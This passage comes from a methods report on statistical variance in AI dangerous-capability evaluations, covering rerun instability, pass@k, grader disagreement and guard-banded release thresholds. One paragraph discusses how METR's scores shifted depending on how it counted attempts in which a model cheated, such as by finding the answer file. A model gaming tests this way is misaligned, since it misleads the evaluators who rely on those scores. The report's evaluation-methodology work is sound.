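Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, found much more instability in a general benchmark for coding agents. It has 16 software tasks, each done once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one, which makes 32 scenario points. They ran an agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on each:

| Passes in five runs | Scenario points |
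|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Half of the 32 points passed in some runs and failed in others. Applying the ceiling formula to these counts gives W = 0.13 and B = 0.07, so the ceiling is about 2.7 and repeating the runs could narrow an interval by at most 39%. That estimate is rough because there are only 32 points and each task appears twice.

These results may overstate how unstable other agents are, because Podivilov and colleagues deliberately chose GLM-5.1, a mid-range model unstable enough to reveal variation. A much stronger or weaker model would have had fewer points with a middling chance of success. But a dangerous-capability test is most important when a model is starting to succeed at tasks it used to fail, and many items are likely to have a middling chance of success at that stage.

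The benchmark's overall quality score hardly changed over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 out of 100. It averages 32 points and six measures, so increases and decreases mostly cancel out. An evaluator who looked only at the overall score would not have known that half the points were unstable.

### What SecureBio's ± can mean

The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 52.0% ± 0.3% over at least ten runs of SecureBio's 322-question virology test. SecureBio does not define the ±, although its stated practice is to disclose enough detail for readers to interpret its results.

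The arithmetic rules out one reading. If the model always passed or always failed each question, the standard error for virology questions of this kind in general would be √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or 2.8 points. If instead it had the same 52% chance on every question, ten runs would reduce the error to 0.9 points, which is the lowest possible value. The 0.3 therefore describes reruns of the same 322 questions. It could still mean several things, each of which implies a different run variance if there were exactly ten runs:

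| Meaning of ± 0.3 | Implied W |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ten run scores | 0.003 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 0.008 |
| One standard error of the average | 0.029 |

The most plausible reading is one standard error, because all 16 models in Zhou and colleagues' coding study had a W of at least 0.011. But that was a different kind of test, so the comparison is only suggestive. On this reading, the virology test is even more settled than the coding problems. Its ceiling is 1.13, and unlimited runs would make the wider interval at most 6% narrower than a single run would.

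SecureBio later scored GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54% on the same test. If that score is equally precise, the two-point gap is nearly five times the standard error of the difference, and a rerun on the same questions would almost certainly put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead again. The two averages aren't enough to tell whether it would also do better on new virology questions, because that depends on how evenly its advantage is spread over the 322 questions.

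The ± values vary a lot between models. On World Class Bio, where they also include some grading noise, SecureBio gives ± 0.6 for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint and ± 3.8 for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro may be less consistent, or SecureBio may have run it fewer times.

### Three out of ten and six out of ten

Tests of long cyberattacks usually have very few items and few runs of each. "The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10.

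The success rate doubled, but ten attempts can't determine a success rate very precisely:

| Checkpoint | Attempts finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the binomial distribution. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would happen about as often.

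The two checkpoints together had 9 successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, chance alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 12 percentage points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to 60 in favour of the later one. AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change from 30% to 60%.

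AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can "meaningfully change our estimates of frontier capabilities". It also had evidence from a second range, Cooling Tower, which the later checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier one had never finished. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, an exact test that combines both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also described the later version as much stronger. The improvement is probably real, but the change from 3 to 6 alone would be weak evidence for it.

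Smaller differences deserve even less attention. The technology news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's May post gives 3 of 10. A difference of one success would be unremarkable even if both tests used the same checkpoint.

AISI's charts of average steps shade the area between the best and worst run. Unlike a confidence interval, which narrows with more runs, this range tends to widen. For normally distributed results, the expected range is 2.3 standard deviations with five runs and 3.5 with fifteen. AISI ran some models 15 times up to a budget of 10 million tokens but only 5 times up to 100 million, so the shading can narrow past 10 million tokens even if the model is no more consistent there. For its separate estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, AISI resamples both tasks and runs, which accounts for variation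 in both.

### When every run succeeds

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* says that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra finished 11. An infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

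Twelve out of twelve is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. For GPT-6 Astra the lower limit is 72% if the interrupted run doesn't count, and 62% if it counts as a failure. Evaluators should decide how to treat interrupted runs before seeing the results, because a model that makes an unusual number of demands on the system could cause some of the interruptions itself. (Mathur describes this one as unrelated.)

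Runs can also differ greatly even when they all pass. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had set a ten-hour limit, at least half of these runs would have failed. At $168 each, the 45 or so attempts needed to distinguish a 30% pass rate from a 60% one would cost about $7,600, which is affordable for a test that could affect a release.

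Repeating the test did not correct a mistake in the set-up. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured router let the model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Every attempt that started with this advantage was easier than AISI intended, so more attempts would only have given a more precise success rate for the easier task.

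### Average success, one success and majority answers

Evaluators can summarise several runs of an item in different ways. The average success rate, which evaluators often call pass@1, estimates the chance that one attempt works. The pass@k score is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. A majority score gives credit only if more than half of the attempts are right.

For an item with success chance p and independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With five attempts:

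| Chance in one attempt | At least one success in five | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Run variation doesn't change the expected average score, but it makes the estimate noisier and raises pass@k. A model that always solves half the items and always fails the other half scores 50% on pass@5, while one with a 50% chance on every item scores 97%. A majority vote across runs makes items the model solves more than half the time look easier and items it solves less than half the time look harder.

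In the AgentLens counts, one agent's score ranges from 47% to 97% depending on how its five runs on each point are summarized. The agent passed every run on 15 of the 32 points (47%), most runs on 23 (72%), and at least one run on 31 (97%). Across all points, it passed 72.5% of its runs.

The average score alone isn't enough to calculate pass@k for a whole test. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 54% of its runs in Zhou and colleagues' study. If it had a 54% chance of passing each problem on every run, its pass@5 would be 98%. Calculating pass@5 from the estimated spread of success rates between problems gives about 71%, because the model fails many problems however often it tries.

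With one item and few runs, pass@k can also be very uncertain. The earlier Mythos checkpoint's 3 out of 10 gives an estimated pass@5 of 83%, but the exact interval for its single-attempt success rate implies a pass@5 anywhere from 29% to over 99%. The later checkpoint's estimated pass@5 is 99%, so the checkpoints differ by only 16 points on pass@5, compared with 30 on average success. As k increases, pass@k approaches 100% for any model that sometimes succeeds, so it becomes less useful for comparing models.

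Developers use different values of k, as the appendix to Epoch AI's analysis shows. OpenAI reports pass@12 for its capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a system to find hidden text, and pass@16 for its cyber ranges. Anthropic used pass@8 for a test of stealing from smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 scenarios (64%) at least once in CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyberattacks. This 64% is not comparable with Mythos 5's 36.7% on the same benchmark, which is the share of individual runs that succeeded.

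The right summary of repeated runs depends on whether an attacker can retry and can recognise success. Someone developing an exploit on their own copy of a program can keep trying and see whether each attempt works. Pass@k is the relevant measure for that threat, with k set by the attacker's budget rather than by the number of runs the evaluator did. Average success fits an attack on a monitored network better, since a failed attempt could alert the defenders and end the operation. AISI's early ranges had no penalty for triggering security alerts, so a real attacker might not be able to repeat those attempts freely.

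Advice about laboratory work is often hard to check. A novice who gets five different explanations for a failed experiment may not know which is right, and testing each could take weeks. Average success is a reasonable measure of the help the novice gets from one answer. If they ask several times and follow the most common answer, majority scoring is a closer measure, although a correct answer can be the most common with less than half the votes when the wrong answers differ. Pass@5 better represents an expert who can spot the good answer among five. For a checkpoint with a 40% chance of answering each item correctly, the majority score would be 32% and pass@5 would be 92%.

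## How much scores change when the grader changes

Average success, pass@k and majority scores all depend on someone or something deciding which attempts succeeded. Another grader might decide differently. Suppose graders A and B mark 100 items out of ten for an old checkpoint and a new one. They can differ in four ways:

| Effect | Example | What more items would do |
|---|---|---|
| Overall severity | B gives every answer one point less than A | Nothing, though the effect cancels when one grader marks both checkpoints |
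| Disagreement on particular items | Only A accepts "check the heat-shock timing" without a duration | Average it out |
| Favouring a particular model | A gives the new checkpoint's longer answers an extra point | Nothing, and the comparison between checkpoints stays wrong |
| Inconsistency on regrading | A gives the same answer 7 one day and 8 the next | Average it out |

Changing the grader can affect scores much more than rerunning the same grader. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for German public administration, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini grade 200 stored answers per task ten times each. The standard deviation of its scores for the same answer was 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, even at temperature zero. When three models from different companies graded the same answers, the standard deviation was 0.10 to 0.22, or 5 to 17 times the variance.

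Part of the gap arose because some graders were stricter than others. Mistral-Large-3 gave answers an average score of 0.898 for faithfulness to the source, while GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. GPT-4o mini marked answers down for causal links that the source didn't state explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted links that the source only implied. An evaluator could resolve that particular difference by adding a sentence about implied links to the rubric.

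In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and integrity. On average, only 34% of the variance came from differences between the texts that the models agreed on. Another 33% came from differences in the models' severity, and 32% came from particular models scoring particular texts unusually high or low (with any regrade noise mixed in). The texts accounted for 74% of the variance in sentiment scores but only 13% in integrity scores, so good agreement on one criterion is weak evidence of good agreement on another. In a biology rubric, for example, graders may agree on whether an answer names the right reagent but disagree on whether the advice would work.

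### What agreement measures show and hide

Kappa compares graders' agreement with what chance would produce. Suppose A and B judge 100 transcripts, 50 from checkpoint X and 50 from checkpoint Y. Both pass 40 of them, both fail 40, with an even split between the checkpoints, and they disagree on the other 20:

| Who passes the 20 disputed transcripts | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Kappa | Effect on the scores |
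|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B pass 10 each, half from X and half from Y | 50% | 50% | 0.60 | None |
| A passes all 20 | 60% | 40% | 0.62 | A's score is 20 points higher |
| A passes 10 from X, B passes 10 from Y | 50% | 50% | 0.60 | A ranks X first, B ranks Y first |

Kappa is almost the same in all three cases, and slightly higher when one grader is much more severe. Each grader's pass rate for each checkpoint would distinguish the cases and is easy to publish. Kappa is also imprecise in small studies. With 100 transcripts, a kappa of 0.60 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.76.

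Rank correlation is unaffected by a constant difference in severity. If A gives five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 and B gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, their rank correlation is 1, although B marks every answer one point lower. Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but handles numerical marks and any number of graders, counts that constant gap as disagreement, so comparing the two measures can indicate whether graders differ in severity. In the German benchmark, alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.68 and the rank correlations were nearly identical, which Dalerci and colleagues take as evidence that the judges differed in more than calibration.

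None of these measures can distinguish disagreement between graders from inconsistency within each grader unless each grader marks the same transcripts twice. If each grader's two sets of marks correlate at 0.8, then the marks of two graders with exactly the same standards will also correlate at only 0.8. Without the second set of marks, an evaluator might mistake inconsistency for disagreement and rewrite the rubric unnecessarily.

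Percent agreement can look high when most verdicts are easy. In *L2-Bench*, a benchmark of language-teaching tasks, practitioners agreed on 89.8% of pass/fail verdicts but had an alpha of only 0.362 (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026). If both figures describe the same pairs of verdicts, chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement, which happens when about 91% of verdicts go the same way.

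Edgell and colleagues' language-model judge had a kappa of 0.746 against the practitioners' majority verdict. They warn that this figure is not comparable with the practitioners' agreement with each other, because a majority vote has already cancelled some individual mistakes. The model's higher kappa therefore doesn't show that it was more reliable than the practitioners. If three people and a model were each right 85% of the time, independently, any two people would agree 74.5% of the time, but the model would agree with the majority 81% of the time despite being no more accurate than any of them.

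We can't infer how well graders agree on biology or chemistry from how well they agree on language teaching or earnings calls. We also can't calculate agreement from Anthropic's chemistry ratings, because each expert rated a different conversation. A developer could measure it by having two or more experts and the candidate model graders score the same hundred stored transcripts, including plenty of borderline ones. Each grader should score some transcripts twice, so that the study also measures how consistent each grader's scores are.

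### Judges on a safety benchmark

Messing measured grader variation on AILuminate, the general safety benchmark. Four models answered 36 prompts, which left 141 responses after three refusals dropped out, and three language-model judges decided whether each response was safe. The variance of the average score came from these sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
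| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge-by-item interaction | 16.7% |
| Interaction between the judge and the wording of the grading prompt | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

These shares apply to the average score, and the shares for a single verdict are quite different. Averaging over 141 items divides the judge-by-item component by 141 but does not reduce the severity component. By Messing's formula, when a judge marks one response, disagreement about particular items must therefore be about 50 times as large as the differences in severity. Someone reading individual verdicts would mostly see disagreements about particular cases and could easily miss the small, steady difference in severity that affects the average score more.

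The judges rated 94% of responses safe. The variance was concentrated in the other 6%, where they disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate. The judge-related share of the variance stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing left out, so no single judge was responsible.

Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49%. Adding two judges alone could have cut it by at most 42% (1 − 1/√3), even if all the error had come from judges. The extra prompts must have helped too, probably by averaging out each judge's reaction to a particular wording. The wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, so varying the prompts with only one judge would have led to the wrong conclusion.

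Three judges are too few to estimate the variance in severity well, so 43.8% is a rough figure. Messing's model also has no term for judges who favour particular systems. MLCommons, which produces AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the work, though the finding is unfavourable to the benchmark.

### Why one grader caps reliability

The missing favouritism term is the one that Anand studied. The data were about 350,000 judgments of 42 systems by nine judges, with three gradings of each answer. Severity and item difficulty cancel when the same judges mark every system on the same items. For I items, G graders and N gradings of each answer, the error that remains is:

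relative error variance = V(system-by-item) / I + V(system-by-grader) / G + V(three-way) / (IG) + V(regrade) / (IGN)

The three-way term is a grader's special reaction to one system's answer to one item. With one grader, G is 1. As the number of items grows, every term with I underneath it shrinks towards zero and only V(system-by-grader) is left. The generalizability coefficient, the measure of reliability used here, can therefore never exceed:

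V(systems) / (V(systems) + V(system-by-grader))

If a grader gives one model's style an extra half-point on every answer, a thousand more answers will only measure that half-point more exactly.

On MT-Bench, the real variance between systems was 0.044 on a scale from 0 to 5. The cap of 0.600 with all nine judges therefore implies a system-by-grader variance of about 0.029. The system-by-item variance was 0.286, about ten times as large, but averaging over 30 items reduces it to under 0.010. The smallest difference between two systems that one judge could reliably detect was 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with 80. By the same formula, it would be about 0.47 with unlimited items.

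With only the six current judges, the cap is 0.798, just below the conventional target of 0.80, but its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the shortfall means little. To reach 0.80 with thirty items, an evaluator would need 25 judges like the nine, or five like the six. The other three sets of items had caps between 0.83 and 0.93 with the six judges, so one good judge could reach 0.80 on those sets with enough items.

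Human graders face a cap as well. Anand reanalysed human and model ratings of news summaries and calculated the ratio of system-by-rater variance to real variance between systems for each group of raters. The ratio was 0.34 for experts, 0.67 for crowd workers and 0.07 to 0.13 for language models. A single rater's cap would therefore be about 0.75 for an expert, 0.60 for a crowd worker and 0.9 for a language model. These results come from one dated task that was probably easy for models, but they weaken the assumption that a human expert is automatically more reliable than a language model.

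Against a fixed threshold, the grader's severity counts as well, so the standard error with one grader can never fall below √(V(grader) + V(system-by-grader)).

### Choosing between two answers

Asking judges which of two answers is better avoids much of the problem, because a severe judge is severe on both. Anand tried this in a smaller experiment with 12 systems, 24 items and four judges. Each judge compared a system's answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, in both orders. The cap rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Part of the rise came from including some very weak models, but the cap was still above 0.95 without them.

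Answer order was a new problem, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results corrects for this, but it doubles the number of comparisons. Subtracting 8.6 points from every system's score would not work, because the advantage differed between systems and reached 25 points for one of them.

A high cap doesn't make a short test precise, either. With thirty items and one judge, the test could distinguish two systems only if their win rates differed by at least 19 points. With 500 items, the required difference fell to 10 points. Unlike in the marking experiment, adding items kept improving precision.

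For a dangerous-capability test, beating the baseline would need to be evidence of danger. Beating GPT-4o mini on a virology question is not, but beating a practising virologist's answer might be, so the threshold could be a win rate against experts. The judges would still need to know which of two confidently written protocols works.

### When runs and grading change together

Many published reruns change the answers and the grading at once. For example, in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one model 23 times with the same settings on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a general test of whether agents can use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

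In every run, the agent attempted the tasks from scratch, a language model wrote new grading criteria for each task, and a judge applied them. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that their 23 scores can't separate these sources of variation, and point out that regrading the same transcripts would.

An evaluator could take the stored transcripts from five of the runs and grade each run ten times with the criteria fixed, then ten more times with new criteria each time. The spread among the first ten scores for each run would be judge noise, and any extra spread among the second ten would come from the changing criteria. Suppose the standard deviations were 2 points with fixed criteria and 3 points with new criteria. The total variance is about 29 (5.4²), so judge noise would account for 4, the changing criteria for 5 (3² − 2²) and the agent for the remaining 20. Eliminating all grading variation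 would then reduce the standard deviation only from 5.4 to 4.5 points.

If all 95 tasks independently had the same 69% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and differences in difficulty would make it smaller. The total is 5.4 points, which suggests that something raised or lowered results on many tasks together in some runs, like the session effects described earlier. Neither the agent's luck on single tasks nor criteria written separately for each task would do that. But 23 runs are too few to be sure.

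The average of all 23 runs, 69.4%, may be no more accurate than a single run's score. Three experts reviewed transcripts from the benchmark and disagreed with the official verdict on 29 of the 95 tasks.

### Regrading with the same rubric and with a new one

In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) separated the judge from the rubric. One model wrote a rubric for each of 100 software tasks, and another used it to score four proposed fixes per task from 0 to 1. When the judge scored the 400 fixes five times with the same rubrics, the standard deviation was 0.020, and 275 fixes got the same score every time. Scores in the middle of the range varied almost three times as much as scores near the top.

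The rubric-writer then produced three independent rubrics per task. Scores for the same fixes varied across rubrics with a standard deviation of 0.081, four times the earlier figure, and the four fixes often changed rank. Averaged over tasks, the three sets of rubrics separated working fixes from broken ones about equally well, so no set was obviously the wrong one.

Regrading with one rubric would have missed nearly all of this variation. Tests such as World Class Bio use fixed rubrics written by experts, which keeps scores comparable between checkpoints. But one expert still chose each rubric's criteria from many possible ones. If a second expert wrote rubrics for a sample of the items without seeing the first set, grading with both would show how much the score depends on that choice.

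Changing a judge's settings can also change its scores. When Gerek and colleagues let the same judge reason before answering, the average score moved by more than 0.10 for 107 of the 400 fixes. An evaluator who changes the model, its settings or its rubric is therefore using a new grader.

### The scoring rule is part of the grader

Graders can agree on everything that happened in a transcript and still produce different scores. In June 2026, the research organisation METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

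Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 50 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 20 cheats. It scores 50% if cheats count as failures, 62.5% if the evaluator drops them and 70% if they count as successes. Such differences are magnified in a time horizon, which METR estimates from a curve fitted to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Because there are few very long tasks, reclassifying a handful of attempts can shift the curve substantially.

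Extra graders don't help here, because they would all apply the same rule. The right rule depends on how the model cheated. A model that finds the answer file has shown little about its ability to do the task, but one that breaks into a simulated network by a route the designers overlooked may have shown the skill the test is meant to measure. Evaluators should choose the rule before seeing the results and, where the choice changes the score as much as it did for METR, publish the score under each plausible rule.

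### Rubrics, reference answers and anchors

A tighter rubric doesn't always make grading more reliable. Boustanifar and Mansouri expected the most agreement on their most explicit task, which told the models to count specific words, such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the length of the text. It produced the least agreement, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.23, against 0.52 across all 13 measures. The texts averaged about 3,900 words, and counting over that length is better done by a program. In a small pilot by Anand, a checklist was also about four times worse at separating systems than a single overall mark. Evaluators should therefore regrade a sample with both rubrics before assuming that the stricter one is better.

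The evidence for reference answers is better. Anand compared a generic rubric with MT-Bench's grading instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and supply model answers for maths, reasoning and coding. With the same systems, items and eight judges, the single-judge cap rose from 0.623 to 0.798. (The match with the six-judge figure is a coincidence.) The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 with thirty items fell from 18 to 3, at no extra cost per call. The instructions, scale and answers all changed together, so it's unclear how much the reference answers contributed.

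Reference answers also need checking, and grading them first is an easy way to find criteria under which correct work loses points. When practitioners graded L2-Bench's expert reference answers against its rubrics, the answers met only 80.9% of the criteria. In the coding study, 47 of 500 known-correct fixes scored below 0.5.

Anchor transcripts are stored answers with marks that experts have already agreed on. They are mixed in with the new transcripts to measure a grader's severity. If a grader marks 20 anchors an average of 0.6 points too high, and the differences from the agreed marks have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correction is to subtract 0.6, with a standard error of 0.22. The anchors should include answers in the new checkpoint's style, because a correction based on an old model's answers won't account for favouritism towards the new one. Training human graders on anchors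 helps them apply the same standard but may not be enough. L2-Bench's practitioners had calibration training, but stable differences in severity still accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance in their ratings of the tasks.

### Programs as graders

Vaghasiya and colleagues compared official verdicts with expert verdicts on two tool-use benchmarks that rely mainly on programmatic checks. The verdicts disagreed on 9.8% of tasks in one benchmark and 20% in the other. In one task, a user asked for the cost of their remaining flights after cancelling two reservations. The agent correctly answered $708, but the program failed the agent because it searched for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, the agent should have returned two orders but did nothing. The program passed the agent because the unchanged database matched the expected state.

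They then built their own benchmark, in which programs check facts such as whether a file exists, and a language model judges only what the programs can't. The model can't override a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 attempts, or 95.5%. That agreement rate is higher than for any of the four benchmarks they audited, though the tasks were different and they were testing their own system.

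In all 19 errors, the benchmark had marked a success as a failure, which lowered the overall pass rate from 87% to 82%. That bias may be tolerable for a leaderboard, but in a dangerous-capability test it makes the model look safer than it is. A developer should therefore have experts read a sample of the failures in particular.

Grading by program works well for cyber tests, where the model either obtains the hidden text or doesn't, and for biology questions with a single numerical answer. It can't determine whether a laboratory protocol would work.

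### Mixed panels and the errors they share

Averaging several graders reduces the effects of severity, item disagreement and favouritism, provided the graders' errors differ. Anand tested this by combining graders into groups of two and three, and the system-by-grader variance fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to group size.

A panel of graders produces more reliable rankings than score levels, because a grader's overall severity doesn't affect its ranking. Using the average variance shares from the earnings calls, one model's ranking has a reliability of 0.52 and its level only 0.34. Averaging seven models raises these to 0.88 and 0.79. The seven-model panel reached 0.80 for rankings on ten of the 13 measures, but for levels on only five. A release threshold applies to levels, so a panel that ranks checkpoints well may still misjudge whether they cross it.

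The judges should come from different developers. Anand compared five open-weight judges and found that those from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as those from the same family. Running one model through a second provider added almost no independent information.

If each pair of graders' errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over G graders is:

(variance of one grader's error) × (1 + (G − 1)ρ) / G

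Averaging the scores of five graders with independent errors would cut the standard error by 55% compared with using one grader. If the graders' errors had a correlation of 0.5, five graders would cut it by only 23%, and no number of graders could cut it by more than 29%.

If all the judges on a panel make the same mistake, their agreement won't reveal it. On three general benchmarks, the length of a system's answers explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems, so the judges seem to have partly rewarded length. In the news-summary data, going from one judge and ten items to nine judges and fifty items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation between the judges' ranking and the experts' rose only from 0.60 to 0.71, and it stopped improving before the panel reached full size.

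Self-preference, the shared error people tend to worry about, explained less than 5% of the system-by-grader variance in Anand's data, and Dalerci and colleagues found no significant sign of it. In biology, a more likely danger is that every model on the panel was trained on the same misleading protocol and passes an answer that repeats it. Experts often review the transcripts on which the panel disagrees. This resolves borderline cases but misses errors that all the graders share, so experts also need to read a random sample of the transcripts on which all the graders agreed.

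## Using measured variation in a release threshold

Suppose a checkpoint scores 74% on a test where the developer treats 80% as the level of concern. Whether a six-point margin is safe depends on the standard error and on what the developer does when the result is inconclusive. In their published policies, developers describe how they handle inconclusive results in some detail but hardly discuss standard errors.

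### How developers use cut-offs

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

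OpenAI leans towards caution when the evidence is unclear. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes its procedures for regulators, commits to "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. That happened with Astra in August 2026, before the model's release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest cyber level in its framework. The assessment was preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier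 RL Training* reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework that month, so the 2025 procedure may not last.

Google DeepMind leaves a margin below its "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also defines "alert thresholds", meant to flag a model before it reaches those levels. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* quotes Google's finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. By October 2026 Google was less definite, writing that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without mitigations, was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and that it had added mitigations in response.

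The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level, which Google calls a "safety buffer", mainly allows for models improving between assessments. Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if models are improving too fast for the buffer. Points used for that improvement can't also cover measurement error. If the alert threshold were 70%, the critical level 80%, and models gained six points between assessments, four points would be left for error, but the checkpoint in the earlier pilot needs about seven with one grader.

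Google may also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the first threshold was a poor guess, but the move should be based on evidence other than the score that crossed the threshold.

Anthropic uses many of its cut-offs to rule out capabilities. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out the next level of AI-research capability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on impressions of the model's work on long tasks and on an employee survey. It had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for such models so that compliance with its policy would not depend on this kind of subjective assessment.

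In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described two ways of handling doubt. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it assumed the model could. For novel weapons, it decided that Opus 5 was below the threshold. Opus 5 had matched Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly beaten it on some, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model in this field.

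OpenAI's and Google's procedures for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold don't specify a confidence level or mention run-to-run or grader variation. OpenAI comes closest by including the "methodological robustness" of results in the evidence its committee considers. When describing the Opus 4.6 decision, Anthropic says it sampled each snapshot several times on agentic tests but gives no rule for using the spread. Some published results have error bars, though OpenAI's cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same problems.

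All three companies therefore rely on overall judgement. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks this works in a company that follows the spirit of its rules and "utterly fails" in one that is putting on a show of safety. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises Google's framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. Stating a decision rule in advance would let outsiders see when a company had used its judgement to override a number, though it wouldn't replace that judgement.

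### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for uncertainty in the assessment, including the chance that testers failed to draw out everything the model can do. Under the Code, evaluations should also be internally valid (correct for the test setting), externally valid (informative about the world outside it) and reproducible.

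The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, how to calculate it, or a confidence level. A developer could base the margin on measured variance components, which would be easier to defend than a round number. NIST's draft guidance, which is also voluntary, has a section on analysing and reporting results.

### Decision rules from metrology

Laboratories have long had to decide whether something meets a limit when the measurement is close to it. Two guides cover this problem. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which writes the standard guidance on measurement uncertainty, published JCGM 106 in 2012. ILAC G8, from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, is guidance for accredited laboratories on how to state whether a product passes.

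Both guides use a guard band, which is a margin between the limit and the value at which the laboratory accepts a result. For a capability score that should stay below a threshold:

highest score that clears the model = threshold − guard band

With a guard band of zero, the evaluator compares the score directly with the threshold. Requiring the upper confidence bound to lie below the threshold is the same as using a guard band of 1.645 standard errors, if the bound is a one-sided 95% bound. It is one-sided because only a true score above the threshold would make clearing the model a mistake. (ILAC's usual guard band is slightly wider, at about two standard errors.)

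The choice of rule determines who has to prove their case:

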